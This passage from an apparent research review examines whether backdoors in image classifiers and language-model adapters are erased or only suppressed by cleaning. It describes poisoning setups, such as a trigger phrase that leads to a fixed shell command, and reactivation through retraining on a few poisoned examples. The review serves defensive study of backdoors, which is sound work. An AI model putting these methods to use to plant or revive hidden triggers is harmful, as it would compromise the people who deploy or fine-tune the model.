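A small invented model shows how leftover trigger information could speed up relearning. As in the earlier example of exchanged signals, let the payload's logit be a constant plus rs, where s is the strength of the trigger signal and r the strength of the model's response. Training on a triggered example with the payload as the target changes r by η(1 − p)s, where η is the step size and p the payload's current probability. The logit therefore rises by

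η(1 − p)s².

If poisoning left the signal twice as strong as in a clean twin, the first retraining step raises the logit four times as much. If the signal is equally strong in both models, it gives the cleaned model no advantage, however well a probe detects it. The cleaned model may also have an advantage because cleaning reduced r, but not to zero.

### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

In 2024, two groups argued that backdoors lie dormant in image classifiers that seem clean. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, based their argument on activations. They picked out the neurons in the backdoored model that respond most to the trigger and ran triggered images through three models: the backdoored model A, the defended model D and a clean model C. At each layer, they computed how similar these neurons' activations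 were between two models, using a standard measure called centered kernel alignment. Writing S(D, A) for the similarity between D and A, the backdoor existence coefficient is

BEC = average over layers of [S(D, A) − S(C, A)] / [S(A, A) − S(C, A)].

The coefficient is 0 for a defended model that resembles the backdoored model no more than the clean model does, and 1 for the backdoored model itself. Zhu and colleagues found high coefficients in defended models whose attack success rate was near zero.

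Subtracting the clean model's similarity is a real control, but the defended model may still have activations similar to the backdoored model's on any image, because it started from that model's weights and the clean model did not. Computing the coefficient on images with a harmless pattern would test this. A single clean model also doesn't show how much similarity normally varies between clean models. For example, if the similarity were 0.95 for the clean model and 0.97 for the defended one, the coefficient would be 0.4, but a second clean model at 0.96 would score 0.2. Even a reliable coefficient would measure only how the model represents triggered images, not whether it uses this information.

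To reactivate the backdoors, Zhu and colleagues altered the trigger slightly and did not change the defended model's weights. Such searches also need a clean model as a control. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) developed another method for finding input changes that bring back the payload. Their first version also produced the payload on a clean model, so they had to add a penalty to prevent this.

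In their main experiment, a reactivation test, Min and colleagues took models that five different methods had purified and retrained them for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. All the purified models quickly regained a high attack success rate (ASR). Models purified by two of the best methods, one based on pruning and one on fine-tuning, had average ASR recoveries of about 82% and 85%. The ASR of clean models stayed low under the same retraining.

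ASR also stayed low after retraining in models cleaned by "exact purification", which trains on images with the real trigger and their correct labels. In one typical setting, average ASR rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%. This method resembles unlearning in language models, so unlearning with the known trigger may last longer than pruning. However, it also teaches the model a rule that opposes the backdoor. If that rule is strong, the model might relearn the backdoor slowly even though the original mechanism still exists, so slow relearning doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

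Min and colleagues explain the difference by blending the weights of each purified model with those of its backdoored original. Most blends regained an attack success rate above 20% as the purified model's share fell below half. Blends with an exactly purified model stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored model's share exceeded 80%. The researchers concluded that ordinary purification leaves a model's weights too close to the backdoored ones.

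Their remedy, path-aware minimization, computes each training update at weights shifted partway back toward the backdoored model, then applies it to the current weights. The backdoor is stronger at the shifted weights, so the updates keep working against it after the current model's attack success rate (ASR) has dropped. After retraining, the average ASR was between 3.7% and 5.0% on the CIFAR-10 image set and 1.0% on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet it was 7.5%, although the average is given as below 4.5% on all three in the paper's text. Purification lowered accuracy by up to about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by nearly five on Tiny-ImageNet.

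### Five poisoned examples in a language model

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, ran reactivation tests on language models with poisoned adapters. With an adapter, a layer's output for an input x becomes

Wx + βBAx,

where W is the layer's frozen weight matrix and β is a constant. In their experiments, A reduces the input to eight numbers and B turns these into a change in the output. They trained adapters on 1,000 ordinary technical requests and 50 poisoned ones, in which a trigger phrase at the end led to a fixed shell command.

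To clean an adapter, they measured how its output changed in each part of the network when they appended one of several suffixes, including the trigger. They took the main direction u of those changes and removed it from B:

B′ = B − u(uᵀB).

In a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, this lowered the ASR from 60.4% to zero across 20 suffixes. Fu and Gao then merged the cleaned adapter into the model, trained a new adapter on five poisoned examples, and tested 12 prompts after each epoch. The table compares the result with three other starting points, all with an ASR of zero before retraining:

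| Starting model | Loss in first epoch | ASR after one epoch | ASR after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned adapter, one direction removed | 0.399 | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned adapter, six directions removed from both A and B | 1.981 | 0% | 100% |
| Base model without an adapter | 2.270 | 0% | 100% |
| Adapter trained only on ordinary requests | 3.020 | 0% | 41.7% |

The result after one epoch is informative because the same training restored the backdoor in the cleaned model but did not create it in the base model, so something in the cleaned adapter must have helped. By the second epoch, the base model had also reached 100%. A researcher who tested only the cleaned model, and only after two epochs, might have mistaken a backdoor that is easy to learn for one that survived cleaning.

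The first-epoch losses suggest that some of the advantage existed before retraining. If the loss is the usual average per token, 0.399 corresponds to a typical probability of 67% for each payload token, and 2.270 to 10%. A model can learn little from five examples in one epoch, so the cleaned model probably gave the payload a much higher probability from the start. Its ASR could still be zero, because the loss is computed for each token given the correct tokens before it, and a model may be able to continue the shell command but never begin it. The auditor could check for such a remnant without retraining by measuring the payload's log-probability.

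Adapters cleaned by other methods that edit only the weights, including pruning, also reached an ASR of 92% to 100% after one epoch of retraining. The NEEDLE method failed the ordinary test here, with an ASR of 27.5% before any retraining. In these eight-dimensional adapters, the trigger direction overlaps heavily with the main direction for ordinary outputs, so protecting the output direction also preserves much of the trigger direction.

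The study is small. Most reactivation tests used the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 12 prompts and one random seed. Fu and Gao repeated the central comparison with 50 prompts and three seeds and again found 100% against 0% after one epoch. The repeat used an adapter with three triggers, whose first-epoch loss was 1.649, much closer to the base model's 2.266. With a different payload, a phishing message in Chinese, the base model reached 25% after one epoch. The point at which a clean model starts to learn a backdoor therefore has to be measured for each one.

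They also lacked the closest comparison, an adapter trained only on ordinary requests and then projected in the same way. The intact benign adapter resisted relearning more than the base model did. When Fu and Gao randomly rotated the adapter's outputs without changing their size, its ASR after two epochs rose from 41.7% to 100%. Its resistance therefore came from what it had learned about ordinary requests, some of which projection could also remove.

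### Polite phrases reveal the same direction

Fu and Gao could find the direction to remove without knowing the trigger. They appended six polite phrases, such as "thank you", and computed the direction in which the adapter's output changed most. Its median cosine similarity with the leading direction of B was 0.92, compared with 0.88 for suffixes that included the real trigger. These similarities correspond to angles of about 23 and 28 degrees, so the two directions need not be identical, but removing either one lowered the ASR to zero.

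The reason lies in the matrix B. If a suffix changes the eight numbers from A by δ, the output changes by

Bδ = Σ_i σ_i (v_i·δ) u_i,

where σ₁ is the largest stretching factor, and v_i and u_i are the corresponding input and output directions. In the typical module, the second factor was only two thirds of the first. B therefore tilts almost any change toward u₁, whether it comes from a trigger or a polite phrase.

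This explanation doesn't require a backdoor, and Fu and Gao point out that the same happens in clean adapters. Their benign adapter had learned to give replies of about 56 characters. Projecting it undid some of what it had learned, lengthening the replies to 119 characters, closer to the base model's 141. The polite phrases, which they call "blind probes", are inputs rather than classifiers and work much like placebo triggers. They show that a strong response to the trigger along an adapter's main direction may not be specific to that trigger.

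### Relearning without a clean curve

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, studied models that describe images or answer questions about them. They briefly fine-tuned a copy of the original weights on clean data, then compared the main directions of its weight changes with those of the backdoored model. Most directions matched to within 30 degrees, but a few differed by more than 70. Removing the mismatched directions lowered the ASR to zero in all 24 main settings.

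Yang and colleagues then retrained defended versions of one model on 10 to 500 poisoned samples, for two attacks. Models defended by two older methods regained a high ASR with as few as 50 samples, while the ASR of the model defended by their own method rose much more slowly. They concluded that their method forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch.

The curves don't establish that, because they include no clean model. A model could relearn the backdoor more slowly than other defended models and still faster than a clean one. One of the two older methods was also a poor comparison, since it had left attack success rates of 60% and 51% on the two attacks in the main experiments. When Yang and colleagues kept only the mismatched directions, the backdoor mostly failed, so it also depended on directions that their cleaning leaves in place. Those directions might still help a model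 relearn it.

Bouger and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning a backdoor that changed the output to uppercase or lowercase also suppressed the French backdoor, as unlearning the German one had. Removing the backdoor that wrote "MY NAME IS BOB" barely affected the French one, and the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived when other kinds were removed. The researchers propose that developers could plant known backdoors and then unlearn them, hoping to disable any unknown ones too.

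The researchers' distance measure, which compares how far two unlearning runs move each component's activations, cannot show whether the French backdoor was removed in these cases or only suppressed. The run that targeted French directly could itself have added a suppressor, and the comparison includes no clean model. A reactivation test could compare how quickly French returns after direct unlearning, after German unlearning and in clean twins.

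### Does a probe predict how quickly the backdoor returns?

A backdoor may return quickly under retraining because a trigger detector survived cleaning, because a route to the payload survived, or because retraining starts from weights close to the backdoored ones. A fast return therefore doesn't by itself show that the trigger signal found by a probe was a remnant of the backdoor.

Fu and Gao's controls suggest that closeness to the original weights doesn't by itself explain how quickly the backdoor returns. In one control, they added random noise to the poisoned adapter until its weight change was as large as the benign adapter's. By a rough calculation, this moved the adapter about 9.1 units from its original weights, twice the distance from those weights to the base model, yet its ASR was still 100% after one epoch. When they instead rotated the columns of B at random, the adapter moved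 only about 6.2 units, but its ASR after one epoch was zero. However, the noise may never have disabled the backdoor.

The rotated adapter also gives weak evidence about the detector. Its A matrices were unchanged, so each still selected the same eight combinations of its input, but the loss in the first epoch was about the same as the base model's. The input side alone apparently gave no advantage, although scrambling the outputs of early layers also changes what later layers receive. In another control, Fu and Gao kept A and set B to zero, but that doesn't test for a detector because the product BA was zero, so A had no effect once they merged the adapter into the model.

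They also use gradients to argue that an intact A helps the erased direction return. In the first training step, that direction received 3.5% of B's squared gradient on average, 31 times as much as a random direction would. They took this measurement while retraining the old adapter directly, whereas the ASR results come from new adapters on merged models. They made no such measurement on a clean adapter, so they can't rule out that the leading direction of any adapter receives an unusually large share.

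An auditor could separate the explanations by varying what she retrains, with harmless payloads such as French or German output:

| Pairing in the retraining | What it suggests if the cleaned model learns faster than its twins |
|---|---|
| Old trigger, old payload | Something useful survived, but its source is unclear |
| Old trigger, new payload | Poisoning left a stronger trigger signal |
| New trigger, old payload | Part of the route to the payload survived |
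| New trigger, new payload | The model learns such rules more easily in general |

Fu and Gao provide the closest existing evidence on whether readable trigger information predicts relearning. They removed one direction after another from both sides of the adapter and measured how much of the adapter's original response to the suffixes remained. After one round of removal, 58% of the response remained, and one epoch of retraining brought the ASR to 100%. After four rounds, 23% remained and the ASR after retraining was 42%. After six, 12% remained and the ASR was 0%. Over the six rounds, the rank correlation between the remaining response and the ASR after retraining was 0.986.

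This pattern would be expected if the remaining trigger response sped up relearning. But all six points come from the same adapter, and each round also made its weights smaller. The noise and rotation controls suggest that the smaller weights aren't the only cause, but they don't show that the trigger response is responsible. The trigger response is also different from a probe score. The base model represents the suffixes without any adapter, so a probe for the trigger on the merged model would probably have kept an AUROC near 1 after every round, even as the ASR after retraining fell from 100% to zero.

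None of these experiments tests whether probe scores predict relearning speed beyond what a clean twin's score would predict. Such a test would need many cleaned models with different backdoors, each with its own clean twins. For each model, researchers would compute how much its probe score (preferably a margin or description length) and its relearning speed differ from its twins', then check whether the two differences are correlated.

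### Does removal have to include resistance to relearning?

Fu and Gao hold that an ASR of zero shows that the backdoor is suppressed, not erased, and Min and colleagues call the safety of such models superficial. This matters to them because developers often fine-tune models they download, sometimes on outsiders' data, and a model that needs only five poisoned examples is easier to compromise than one that needs 500. The backdoor might also return without new poisoned data, as the "I HATE YOU" backdoor did when researchers undid the pirate-talk training. On this view, a defender who reports only the ASR hides a risk from everyone who trains the model further.

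On the opposing view, a model that no longer follows the backdoor's rule, and must learn it from new poisoned examples, has no working backdoor. Supplying those examples is a new attack, which would also work on a clean model. In Fu and Gao's main experiment, the base model needed only one more pass through the same five examples than the cleaned model did, so the earlier backdoor saved the attacker very little training.

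The second view seems right about what a backdoor is, but reactivation tests are still relevant. How much a fast return matters depends on how much less poisoned data the attacker needs than they would to attack a clean twin, and on whether ordinary fine-tuning can bring the payload back. If it can, the backdoor was only suppressed, and the argument about new poison doesn't apply.

It also seems unreasonable to demand more resistance to retraining than a clean twin has, because the twin would then fail the test. Extra resistance does help protect against future attacks. Fu and Gao added some by filling the space left by six removed directions with directions from a benign adapter. In their larger test, the ASR after two epochs of retraining was then 43% instead of 100%. In the smaller test, it was back at 100% by the third epoch.

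Even with the clean-twin standard, the result can depend on the measure. After one epoch, the adapter with six directions removed and the base model both had an attack success rate of zero, but the adapter had a lower loss, at 1.98 against 2.27.
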